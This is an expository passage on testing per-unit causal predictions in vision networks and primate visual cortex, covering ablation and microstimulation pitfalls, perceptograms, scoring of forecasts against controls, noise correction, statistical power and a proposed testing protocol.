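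Such states are a problem because training shapes a network's later layers only on the combinations that training pictures produce. Their response to a face with no eyes may therefore be arbitrary. The measured effect is then real, but it is weak evidence about the unit's role on ordinary pictures. A forecast made near the normal state also may not apply to the new one, as Guo and colleagues found when they steered features of language models well beyond their usual activity.

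Two signs can reveal an abnormal state in a network. One is the distance in the table, which a researcher can calculate for a whole layer and compare with the distances of ordinary pictures. The other is an effect that changes abruptly as the steering gets stronger. Suppose steering at strength 1 lowers a score by 0.2 and strength 2 lowers it by 0.4, but strength 3 makes the network classify the picture as an unrelated object. The last result probably reflects something other than the unit's usual contribution. The choice of ablation also matters, because even a replacement value taken from another picture can clash with the rest of the layer.

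Electrical stimulation of cortex evokes activity that is abnormal in its timing as well as its pattern. Yun and colleagues found that a single pulse evoked spikes with delays of up to 12 milliseconds, typically followed by inhibition that lasted up to 150 milliseconds. Stronger currents lengthened the inhibition. Mehrer and colleagues delivered 300 pulses per second, or one every 3.3 milliseconds, so about 45 more pulses could arrive before the inhibition from the first had ended. Their formula omits this inhibition and raises activity by a constant amount.

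The inhibition might also have disturbed the response to the two choice pictures, whereas the simulation disturbed only the response to the sample. The pulses ended 25 milliseconds before the choice pictures appeared, and IT neurons take another 70 to 80 milliseconds to respond to a picture. If the inhibition lasted for 150 milliseconds after the final pulse, it would have overlapped with the first 45 to 55 milliseconds of that response. The experimenters could test whether this matters by delaying the choice pictures by another 100 milliseconds and seeing whether the bias changes.

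More stimulation doesn't always produce more activity, either. *Activation and depression of neural and hemodynamic responses* reports that lower pulse frequencies activated mouse visual cortex more strongly. A period of reduced activity followed, and it was most pronounced at slightly higher frequencies. The formula instead predicts that activity always rises with pulse frequency until it reaches the ceiling.

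The strength of the pulse can reverse its lasting effect. *Biologically constrained cortical circuit model explains paradoxical responses to microstimulation* describes a simulation in which weak pulses leave lasting inhibition. Strong pulses drive the inhibitory neurons nearest the electrode so hard that they stop firing, which leaves lasting excitation there and inhibition around it. Recordings from the primary visual cortex of human volunteers showed the same transition. If a site's behavioural effect vanishes or reverses at a higher current, the experimenter should therefore suspect that the stimulation did not act as intended before suspecting that the tuning map is wrong.

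Pictures can push visual cortex beyond the range of activity measured on ordinary photographs, so it is hard to say which states no picture can produce. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, activity at one site ranged from 54 to 294 spikes per second on unaltered photographs, where each figure adds up the spikes of several neurons. Altered pictures that looked almost the same to a human raised the average to 514. At a second site, the range was 78 to 223, and the altered pictures raised the average to 252. An abnormal state is still a warning that the forecast may not apply, but it doesn't prove that the cortex could never reach that state through vision.

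### Compensation

Later units can compensate for an ablated unit, making the measured effect smaller than the unit's normal contribution. Suppose a unit adds 4 to the score for "ski resort", but ablating it lowers the score by only 1. The other 3 must have come from units that changed their activity in response. A researcher can check this by ablating the unit again while holding every later unit at the activity it had before the first ablation. If the score now falls by 4, the later units were compensating.

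Interpretability researchers call this self-repair and have studied it mainly in language models. Nothing about it requires language, though. Some of it can arise from simple arithmetic in layer normalisation, a step that transformers for both text and images use to keep activity at a standard scale. In a simplified version, the step divides a list of activities by its overall length:

| | Before the step | Length | After the step |
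|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| First unit ablated | (0, 8) | 8 | (0, 1.0) |

The rescaling makes the second unit 25% stronger, although the ablation did not target it. This restores part of what the ablation removed if both units support the same answer, but makes the loss worse if the second unit supports a competing answer.

The closest results from vision networks, such as those of Meyes and colleagues, show that removing two units together can do more damage than their separate effects predict. This could happen because later units adjust when others are removed, or because spare units carried the same information all along and didn't change. Only holding the later units fixed can show which explanation is right.

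Animals can compensate for a disturbance on several timescales. A brain has weeks to adapt to a permanent lesion, which may be one reason lesions of IT gave less consistent deficits than muscimol did. Randomly mixing stimulated and unstimulated trials prevents a monkey from preparing for a particular pulse, but the monkey can still adjust more slowly over a session, as with the bias towards the opposite answer in the MT experiments.

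This bias shifts the curves for stimulated and unstimulated trials by about the same amount, so it mostly cancels out if the researchers compare trials from the same session. It would mislead them if they compared stimulated trials with a baseline recorded the week before. They can detect it by checking whether the unstimulated curve moves away from its earlier position once a session includes stimulation.

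### When the same pulse has different effects

The response to a pulse also depends on what the cortex is already doing. In *Visual stimuli amplifies the effect of optogenetic stimulation in the inferotemporal cortex*, researchers shone the same light pulse on IT while monkeys looked at pictures or at a blank screen. Neural activity during the pulse was significantly lower with the blank screen. This fits the monkeys' difficulty in detecting the pulse without a picture, but total activity could be lower simply because there was no picture to respond to, even if the pulse added the same amount of activity each time.

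To separate these possibilities, researchers have to estimate what the activity would have been without the pulse and subtract it. For each stimulated trial, *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (2025) estimates how activity would have continued from the same starting value without stimulation, and treats the difference as the response. This response depended significantly on the starting value in 97.4% of channels, where about 5% would be expected by chance.

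A fixed formula can't represent this. One alternative is to learn the effects of stimulation from data and keep correcting them. Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2024), in *MiSO*, did this in the prefrontal cortex of one monkey, through an array of 96 electrodes. They stimulated two electrodes at a time, which allows 4,560 different pairs. That is too many to test in one session, so they had to pool results across days, although the neurons that an electrode picks up change from day to day. The method has four steps:

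1. Summarise the activity of all the electrodes in a few numbers. Neurons tend to vary together, so four numbers describe much of what they share.
2. Rotate each day's summary to match that of a reference day, using electrodes that worked on both days. The pooled results then share one set of axes.
3. Train a small convolutional network on the pooled results to predict the response to every pair, including pairs that nobody has tried. This works because nearby electrodes tend to evoke similar responses.
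4. Choose a target state and stimulate the pair whose predicted response is closest to it. Measure the response, correct the prediction for that pair, and choose again. On 5% of trials, pick a pair at random in case a better one exists.

The correction in the last step is:

new prediction = old prediction + *a* × (measured response − old prediction)

Here *a* is 1/*N* on the *N*th test of that pair in the session, but never less than 0.1. The paper prints the difference the other way round, presumably by mistake, since that would move the prediction away from the data. If the prediction is 2.0 and the first trial gives 1.0, *a* is 1 and the new prediction is 1.0. If the second trial gives 1.6, *a* is 0.5 and the prediction becomes 1.3. From the tenth trial on, the prediction moves a tenth of the way toward each new result, so it can follow a slow drift.

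As a result, the first trial with a pair completely replaces the network's prediction for it, even though a single trial is noisy and the prediction came from about 2,000 trials. The network therefore mostly determines which pairs the method tries first. A smaller first correction might preserve more of what the network had learned.

Over three sessions, the method brought activity closer to the target than random pairs or no stimulation did. It also came closer than a version limited to single electrodes, but not significantly (p = 0.079). In separate tests with single electrodes, starting from earlier days' results worked about as well as starting from same-day measurements. That would be useful for arrays whose signals change or decline between sessions, as they did in monkey 1.

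MiSO does not account for the state of the cortex just before the pulse. Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2025) developed a second method, *OMiSO*, that does. On each trial, while a monkey remembered the position of a target, OMiSO chose five of 20 candidate electrodes to stimulate. It recorded activity for a quarter of a second, computed for 50 milliseconds, and then stimulated for 40 milliseconds. A model that used both the electrode pattern and the earlier activity predicted the response better than a model that used either alone.

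OMiSO also uses a second network to solve the reverse problem of choosing which electrodes to stimulate to reach a target. Given the current state and the target, this network scores each electrode's suitability from 0 to 1. The system usually stimulates the five electrodes with the highest scores. If the result is within a set distance of the target, training raises those five scores, and otherwise it lowers them.

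Over 14 sessions, OMiSO came closer to its targets than MiSO did (p = 0.01). It also came closer than a version of itself that used the earlier activity but never updated (p = 0.05). That fixed version did not do significantly better than a fixed version that ignored the earlier activity (p = 0.3). There is good evidence that the earlier activity improves prediction, but weaker evidence that using it improves control. Much of OMiSO's advantage may come from updating.

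Both methods aim to produce a particular state of neural activity in prefrontal cortex, not a particular choice. For OMiSO, Minai and colleagues set the current and pulse rate to avoid obvious changes in behaviour. Their results concern how pulses affect neural activity. A similar method in IT would still need a model of how that activity leads to a choice, and it would need to record neurons right after each pulse.

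A researcher can test whether the effect of stimulation depends on the activity just before the pulse by sorting stimulated trials by that activity and comparing the effects. If the effect differs between the groups, the average for a site may describe neither group. A change in the effect between the first and last hour of a session means that the response is drifting.

A trained network doesn't drift, but the effect of disturbing a unit can still depend on the picture. Activating Bau and colleagues' "door" units could add a door to a building but almost never to the sky. If ablating a unit lowers a score by 4 on half the pictures and raises it by 4 on the rest, the average effect is zero, and a correct forecast of zero would hide the fact that the unit matters on every picture. Plotting the effect for each picture would show this.

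### What did the monkey see?

When a monkey chooses a particular image more often under stimulation, its choices between two pictures can't show whether it saw something like that image or saw something odd and guessed. Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, found a way to depict how stimulation changes a monkey's view of a picture, by searching for an altered picture that the monkey confuses with being stimulated.

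The experimenters made neurons in the IT cortex of two monkeys sensitive to light and placed a grid of small lamps over them. Each lamp activated about a cubic millimetre of tissue. Light works better than electrical current here because it doesn't excite passing axons. On each trial the monkey looked at a computer-generated picture for one second. After 400 milliseconds the picture changed for 150 milliseconds and then changed back. On a random half of the trials, a lamp lit up during the change. The monkey then reported whether it had been stimulated, and got a drink only if it was right. Earlier work had shown that monkeys could not detect the light when the cortex under it lacked the light-sensitive protein.

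When the researchers first introduced the changing pictures, the rate of false alarms (reports of stimulation on trials without any) rose from 8% to 39.2% in one monkey and from 5.2% to 37.6% in the other. The monkeys missed no more pulses than before, so greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the rise. This suggests that stimulation looked to them like a change in the picture. Within a day they had learned to tell most picture changes from stimulation, and false alarms fell to 8.3% and 6.2%.

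The search used the mistakes the monkeys still made. An image generator made 400 to 1,000 randomly altered versions of each starting picture. A second program kept the versions that caused false alarms without increasing misses, and the generator produced new variants of them. The cycle continued, usually for about five rounds, until a family of related pictures, shown at least 12 times, fooled the monkey at least 60% of the time. Shahbazi and colleagues call the best picture in such a family a perceptogram. They mixed the promising pictures with many random ones so that the monkeys would not learn that reporting stimulation was no longer rewarded.

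They completed this search 32 times, at seven places in IT and with 15 starting pictures. The final pictures caused false alarms on 70.2% of showings on average, compared with roughly 3% to 6% for random alterations. The 70.2% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the search stops at a success. For example, a family with a true rate of 50% has about a one in five chance of passing the 60% mark in 12 showings. But luck can't explain most of the gap. When the researchers assigned the false alarms to pictures at random, the best families scored significantly lower than the real ones.

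Other checks support the idea that the pictures resemble what the monkeys saw:

- Brighter light produced perceptograms that differed more from the starting picture.
- A second search at the same place, with the same picture, arrived at a similar result 24 days later in one monkey and 10 days later in the other. This also suggests that the brain had not compensated for the stimulation in the meantime.
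- When the researchers showed a perceptogram between two copies of a different picture, false alarms fell to 0% and 2%. The monkeys were evidently matching a change relative to the picture around it, not recognising a particular image.

Perceptograms from the same place in IT had little in common. Shahbazi and colleagues used an object detector to list the objects that appeared in each perceptogram but not in its starting picture. For perceptograms from the same place, these added objects overlapped by 0% in one monkey and 7% in the other, no more than for perceptograms from different places. What the monkey saw during stimulation depended heavily on the picture it was looking at. The detector is a crude measure, since it might not count a change of texture or shape as a new object, but the result still counts against any forecast that stimulating a site always adds that site's preferred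 feature.

Most of the perceptograms also looked unnatural. Only three out of 20, including one of a dog that had stuck out its tongue, counted as natural images under the researchers' scoring rule. Stimulating a small piece of IT therefore usually seems to produce a percept unlike ordinary objects, which is expected if the stimulation causes an abnormal pattern of activity. In the experiments that used image sequences, both choice pictures came from a generator trained to make realistic images, so neither may have looked much like what a stimulated monkey saw.

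### Faces where there are none

In the 2024 experiments, the researchers could not record from the stimulated neurons, so they did not know what those neurons responded to most strongly. In 2026, Shahbazi and colleagues repeated the method with electrical stimulation, using one array in a face patch and another in central IT. Perceptograms from the face patch had a common feature, unlike those from a single site in 2024. Faces emerged in them whether the starting picture was a face or another object. Stimulation outside the patch did not add faces to pictures of objects.

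The faces appeared only on the side of the picture opposite the stimulated hemisphere, while stimulation outside the patch distorted the whole picture. This is consistent with recordings in which the face neurons responded more strongly to faces on the opposite side. The conference abstract doesn't report the number of sites or pictures. If the result holds up, it suggests that tuning predicts what is perceived where neighbouring neurons share a preference, which is also where it best predicts choices. It also means that a model should represent which half of the picture a pulse affects, because a forecast that compares whole pictures could overestimate the effect of a change confined to one side.

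A human patient can describe the experience. Schalk and colleagues (2017) stimulated the brain of a 26-year-old man who had electrodes in place to locate the source of his epileptic seizures. He saw faces in an orange football and in a featureless box, as the blogger Neuroskeptic (2017) recounts in *Facephenes*. These illusory faces, which the researchers called facephenes, seemed to lie on top of whatever he was looking at without otherwise changing how it looked. Stimulating sites that responded preferentially to colour produced rainbows instead.

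This agrees well with the monkeys' face-patch perceptograms, but other patients have reported no such effects. In *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, patients almost always noticed stimulation of early visual areas but rarely noticed it in the fusiform face area, a face-selective region on the underside of the brain. When they did see something, they described simple shapes and colours, never faces. Which hemisphere was stimulated may explain some of the disagreement. In other patients, only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked, while stimulating strongly face-selective sites on the left produced spots of light and similar effects. A site's preference for faces is therefore not enough to predict that stimulating it will make a person see a face.

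### Pictures drawn from a stimulated model

Mehrer and colleagues had no perceptograms from their monkeys, so they generated pictures of how stimulation changed their model's activity. They fitted a linear formula to convert activity in the model's deepest layer into the 512 numbers their image generator takes as input, using 30,000 pictures without stimulation. They then showed the model other pictures, simulated a pulse at a face-selective site, and used the generator to turn the disturbed activity into a picture. In one example a cat's tail turned into a second face, and in another a bear's face grew larger. A second method, with a different kind of generator, turned a piece of fruit into a human face. Stimulating sites with little preference for faces did not reliably have this effect.

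They also describe a shuffled control, which takes the changes that the pulse makes to units at the most face-selective site and reassigns them at random across the layer before the generator produces an image. The total amount of change stays the same, but it is no longer concentrated on a cluster of face units. If faces disappeared, the face units would be responsible for them, but if faces still appeared, they would come from disturbing the model in general or from a generator that tends to produce faces when its input is unusual.

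Even a perfect result on this control would be evidence only about the model and the generator. The formula learned from ordinary pictures that activity in face units goes with faces, so adding activity to those units should make the generator draw a face whether or not a monkey would see one. The generator also makes almost any input look fairly natural, but most of the monkeys' perceptograms did not look natural. The most striking examples used a simulated current of 1,000 microamps, 20 times the current in the monkey experiments. If the radius of the spread grows with the square root of the current, a common rule of thumb, such a pulse covers 20 times the area.

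Researchers could test the model's drawings as forecasts by showing them to a monkey. They would stimulate the matching site on half the trials, show the drawing on some of the others, and count how often the monkey reports stimulation on those trials. A rate near 70% would mean the drawing is about as good as a perceptogram, and a rate near 5% would mean the model is wrong about what the monkey sees. This would take far fewer trials than a full search, which needs 30,000 to 50,000 trials over 14 to 20 working days for one picture at one site.

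A quicker check is to measure how easily the monkey detects the pulse. Shahbazi, Azadi and Afraz (2024), in *Behavioral detectability of optogenetic stimulation of inferotemporal cortex*, found that monkeys detected stimulation best on the pictures that the stimulation distorted most, with a correlation of 0.71. If a monkey can't detect a pulse while looking at a picture, a forecast that the pulse will greatly shift its choices for that picture is probably wrong. The experimenter can learn this before running the choice task.

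## Scoring per-unit predictions

After checking that an intervention worked as intended, researchers can compare the forecasts with the results. A single score isn't enough, because a forecast can rank the units correctly and still be badly wrong about how much each one matters.

### Direction, order and size

Suppose a researcher predicts how many percentage points of accuracy a network will lose from ablating each of five units, then ablates them one at a time.

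| Unit | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted drop | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Measured drop | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Error | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The predicted direction was right for all five units, since accuracy fell each time. But if ablation lowers accuracy for 90% of a network's units, someone who knows nothing about them can be right 90% of the time by always predicting a drop. The researcher should compare the direction score with the score from always guessing the more common direction.

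The correlation measures how well the predictions captured the differences between units. The predicted drops differ from their average by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the measured drops differ from theirs by −2, −2, 1, 0 and 3. The products of these paired differences add up to 24. The squared differences add up to 40 for the predictions and 18 for the measurements, so the correlation is 24 / √(40 × 18), or 0.89. A rank correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.87. Of the ten possible pairs of units, the predictions put eight in the right order and one (C and D) in the wrong order, and the remaining pair had equal measured drops.

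The predicted sizes were much less accurate. The slope of the best-fitting line is 24 / 40, or 0.6, so each extra point of predicted drop came with only 0.6 points of measured drop on average. The mean absolute error is 3 points. Predicting no drop for any unit would have given the same error, because the measured drops average 3 points.

Because the error is so regular, multiplying each prediction by 0.6 and then subtracting 0.6 reduces the mean error to 0.8 points. But the multiplier and the offset come from the same five units, so the researcher would have to test the corrected predictions on other units.

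The most important score depends on what the prediction is for. An experimenter choosing the most effective electrode needs the predicted effects to be in the right order, while someone explaining how much a network relies on a unit also needs the size of the effect to be right. Published tests often omit at least one of order, size and direction. For example, Schrimpf and colleagues did not score size in their 2024 tests, and Molchanov and colleagues did not score direction in theirs.

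### Testing more than the largest forecasts

Researchers who want large effects tend to test the units with the largest forecasts, but this makes a good predictor look worse. If the researcher above had tested only units C, D and E, the correlation would have been 0.65 instead of 0.89. The forecasts would have covered a range of 4 points instead of 8, so similar errors would have disturbed the order more. The loss can be proportionally larger with many units. If forecasts are normally distributed and correlate with outcomes at 0.5 across all units, the correlation is only about 0.26 within the fifth of units with the largest forecasts.

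The same choice can also make a poor predictor look good. Suppose 240 of a network's units matter for recognising ski resorts. A predictor forecasts large effects for 50 units, of which 40 matter, and no effect for the rest. Testing only those 50 would show that the predictor was right 80% of the time, but would not reveal the 200 important units it missed.

Baba and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on gloss by stimulating throughout the region they had mapped, whether or not the local neurons were selective. They found gloss-selective activity at eight of 32 locations, and stimulation significantly shifted the monkeys' judgements at nine. Few locations were in both groups, so they would have missed most of the effects if they had stimulated only where they found selective neurons.

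A better sample covers the whole range of forecasts and includes many units with a predicted effect near zero. For those units, the researcher should decide beforehand how small an effect counts as none, for example less than half a percentage point. A nonsignificant result is not enough to show that the effect is that small, because a noisy measurement of a large effect can also be nonsignificant.

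### Controls

Each control tests a different way in which forecasts could seem to succeed.

| Control | What it would mean if the control did as well |
|---|---|
| Units chosen at random | The predictor does not help to find important units |
| Units predicted to do nothing | The predictor cannot tell important units from unimportant ones |
| Forecasts shuffled among the units | The match could be luck |
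| A forecast from tuning alone | The more complicated predictor adds nothing |
| A change of equal size in a random direction | The network is reacting to being disturbed, whatever the unit |

Random units should be about as active on the test pictures as the chosen units. Otherwise the comparison is too easy, since ablating a unit that is already at zero does nothing.

The five forecasts above can be shuffled in 120 ways, and four of these give a correlation of at least 0.89, so a match this good would occur by chance about 3% of the time. In a deep network, the researcher should also shuffle the forecasts within each layer. If ablations do more damage in early layers, forecasts based only on each unit's layer will beat an ordinary shuffle but not a shuffle within layers.

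The tuning-only forecast has to cover the same units as the forecast it is compared with. Even then, showing that one predictor is better takes many units. To distinguish a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 with 80% probability, a researcher would need about 160 units per predictor if each predictor were tested on different units. Testing both on the same units usually reduces this number, because the same measurement noise then affects both. A convolutional layer with 512 channels has enough units for this comparison, but an electrode array with a dozen usable sites doesn't.

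In a layer with 768 activities, a random direction used as a control typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given feature, so it hardly disturbs that feature. But ordinary pictures may never move the activity in that direction, and disturbing it may therefore have little effect on later layers. A harder control takes the difference between the activities for two random pictures and scales it to the size of the original intervention. If this does as much damage as ablating the unit, the unit's identity probably matters little.

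### Correcting for noise

Noise makes a forecast look worse than it is. Suppose researchers measure the effect at every site twice. The correlation between the two sets of results is the reliability of the outcome, which is 1 if there is no noise and 0 if there is nothing else. Forecasts have a reliability too, because researchers build them from noisy recordings or a limited set of pictures. If the two kinds of error are unrelated:

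r_observed = r_true · √(reliability of forecast × reliability of outcome)

Noise lowers the measured correlation. It leaves the covariance between forecasts and outcomes unchanged but increases the spread of the measurements, and the correlation formula divides by that spread. For example, if the true correlation is 0.8, the forecasts contain no noise and the outcomes have a reliability of 0.5, the expected measured correlation is 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57.

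Researchers can estimate the reliability of the outcome without repeating the experiment by splitting the trials at each site into two halves, calculating the effect in each half and correlating the two sets of effects across sites. This correlation underestimates the reliability of the full data because each half contains fewer trials, so researchers correct it with the Spearman–Brown formula. If the halves correlate at *r*, the reliability of the full data is 2*r* / (1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.33 between halves becomes 0.5. The same formula gives the benefit of running more trials. Doubling the trials would raise a reliability of 0.5 to 0.67, and the expected correlation in the example from 0.57 to 0.65.

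*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023) used this approach to score networks that predict brain scans. It fitted a separate prediction to each of a listener's three scans, which gave the reliability of both the prediction and the brain's response.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of the true correlation, but this estimate is very unstable in small experiments. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (2023) describes a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Researchers should therefore also report the uncorrected correlation, and should not use the correction to present a weak result as a success.

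A network gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, but its results are still noisy if the prediction is supposed to hold for new pictures. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so a 4-point drop in accuracy on one class is a net loss of two images. Another 50 images of the same class might show no drop or a drop of 8 points. Splitting the test images into halves measures this noise, just as splitting a monkey's trials does for noise between trials.

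### How many units to test

Small experiments often miss real correlations. If the true correlation is 0.5, an experiment with nine sites will find a significant one (p < 0.05, two-sided) only about 27% of the time. The calculation uses the Fisher transformation, which turns a correlation *r* into a number *z* whose error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of *z* is about 1 / √(n − 3), where *n* is the number of sites. For a correlation of 0.5, *z* is 0.549. With nine sites the standard error is 0.408, so the expected result is 0.549 / 0.408, or 1.35 standard errors above zero. Significance requires 1.96 standard errors, 0.61 more than expected, and a normally distributed result exceeds its expected value by at least that much about 27% of the time.

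To find the correlation 80% of the time, the researcher needs about 29 sites. The number depends heavily on the strength of the correlation:

| True correlation | Chance of detection with 9 sites | Sites needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 29 |
| 0.8 | 77% | 10 |

Noise increases these numbers. When noise reduces a correlation of 0.8 to 0.57, the experiment needs about 22 sites instead of 10.

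When a small experiment does find a significant correlation, the value is usually too high. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* (2025) explains that only extreme correlations reach significance in small samples. With nine sites, the measured correlation has to be at least 0.67 to be significant, so an experimenter studying a true correlation of 0.5 will either miss it or overstate it by a third or more.

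*Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity* (2023) repeatedly drew 15 people at random from a larger group and calculated each sample's correlation between how often people blink and how much dopamine their striatum can make. The 95% interval ran from −0.42 to 0.62, so two teams with 15 participants each could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

Mehrer and colleagues' second monkey experiment had nine sites. With that few, a model with a true correlation of 0.5 would miss significance about three times in four, so the lack of a significant correlation is only weak evidence against their model. The significant correlations of 0.58 and 0.53 in the first experiment are probably somewhat too high, because with about 15 and 19 points they had to reach 0.51 and 0.46 to be significant. Noise in the monkeys' choices would have lowered the correlations, but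 readers can't correct for it because the researchers report the reliability of the recordings and not of the shifts in choices.

### Trying the methods on systems with known workings

A prediction can score well even if it rests on a wrong idea of what a unit does. Researchers can find out how often ablation and tuning mislead by applying them to a system they already understand.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated removing each of the 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours and, after each single removal, checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, which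 might suggest that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. Tuning was similarly misleading. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that they show as examples were not directly involved in setting it.

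The lesion results were perfectly reliable, in that removing the same transistor again would stop Donkey Kong again. A forecast based on the first test would therefore score 100% on the second. It would probably fail for a fourth game, since Jonas and Kording expect the results not to generalise. Testing a new behaviour can therefore show whether a researcher has understood a unit in a way that repeating the same test can't.

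A chip is an imperfect model of a brain because its designers planned every part and it has much less redundancy, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Artificial networks resemble brains more closely, and Lindsay recommends them as a testing ground. Lindsay and Bau make the same case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, where they call such tests "much-needed".

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran this kind of test on a small network evolved to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. It scored 175 with noise as its input and 129 with its connection weights shuffled, so its score depended on both its input and the arrangement of its weights.

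Silencing units one at a time suggested that unit 0 hardly mattered, but cutting unit 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. This seems impossible, because silencing unit 0 also removes that connection.

Unit 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Another unit excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that self-connection, unit 0 becomes too active and the player freezes. Silencing the whole unit does no harm because the network then can't select that action. Removing both the self-connection and the exciting input also restores the score.

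In this simplified version with invented scores, the rest of the network stays intact.

| Connections cut | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| Brake only | 100 |
| Exciting input only | 300 |
| Both | 300 |

A forecast that adds up the effects of single cuts would predict a loss of 200 points for cutting both, but the actual loss is zero.

Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore lesioned many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a shared result fairly. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) describes how to apply it to lesions. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is added to a partly lesioned system, over all possible orders of adding the parts. Starting with both connections cut, adding the brake first changes the score by 0, and adding it after the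 exciting input changes the score by +200, so its value is +100. Adding the exciting input changes the score by −200 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its value is −100. Single cuts gave 200 for the brake and 0 for the exciting input, so they did not reveal the harm that the exciting input can do.

In the real network, unit 0 had the highest Shapley value. The researchers repeated the analysis on the network that received only noise and found, as expected, that no unit contributed anything. They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between units' activity. Lesions that changed these correlations more tended to lower the score more. The two single-lesion measures therefore gave similar results, though both differed from the Shapley values. This similarity is only weak support for the two measures if both miss the same effects.

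Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. Single lesions are a biased measure of how much a unit contributes, but they correctly show the effect of silencing that unit alone, which is what a per-unit prediction forecasts. A Shapley value would be a poor forecast of that effect, since it would make silencing unit 0 look disastrous. Lesion effects and Shapley values also differ when units can replace one another, like the string players in the orchestra analogy of *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024).

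Testing every combination of units is impossible in a large network, and Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders even for their small one. Testing pairs is a practical compromise. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, but a random sample of a few hundred is enough to test whether forecasts for single units can be added together.

### A protocol for a vision network

For one layer of an image classifier, a complete test could go like this:

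1. Choose the behaviour and the intervention, for example accuracy on ski resorts after mean ablation of one channel. Divide the pictures into one set for making forecasts and another for testing them.
2. Calculate a signed forecast, in percentage points, for every channel. Make a second forecast from tuning alone, with a line fitted on the forecasting pictures to convert selectivity into percentage points.
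3. Choose about 100 channels that cover the whole range of forecasts, including at least 30 with forecasts near zero. Add 50 channels at random, so that there is also a fair sample of the layer.
4. Fix everything in a dated file before ablating any channel on the test pictures. This includes both sets of forecasts, the replacement values, the list of channels, the smallest effect that counts as real and the result that would count as failure.
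5. Ablate the channels one at a time on the test pictures. For each channel, also make a change of equal size in a random direction. Record the results separately for two halves of the pictures to measure their reliability.
6. Score direction, order and size separately. Compare each score with those of the tuning forecast and the shuffled forecasts, and report the channels where the forecast failed.
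7. Ablate a few hundred random pairs and compare the results with the sums of the single forecasts.
8. Train the same network again from a different random starting point and repeat the test. Channel 12 in the new copy has no special relationship to channel 12 in the old one, so the researcher has to calculate new forecasts with the same method and settings. If they score much worse, the method was probably tuned to the first network.
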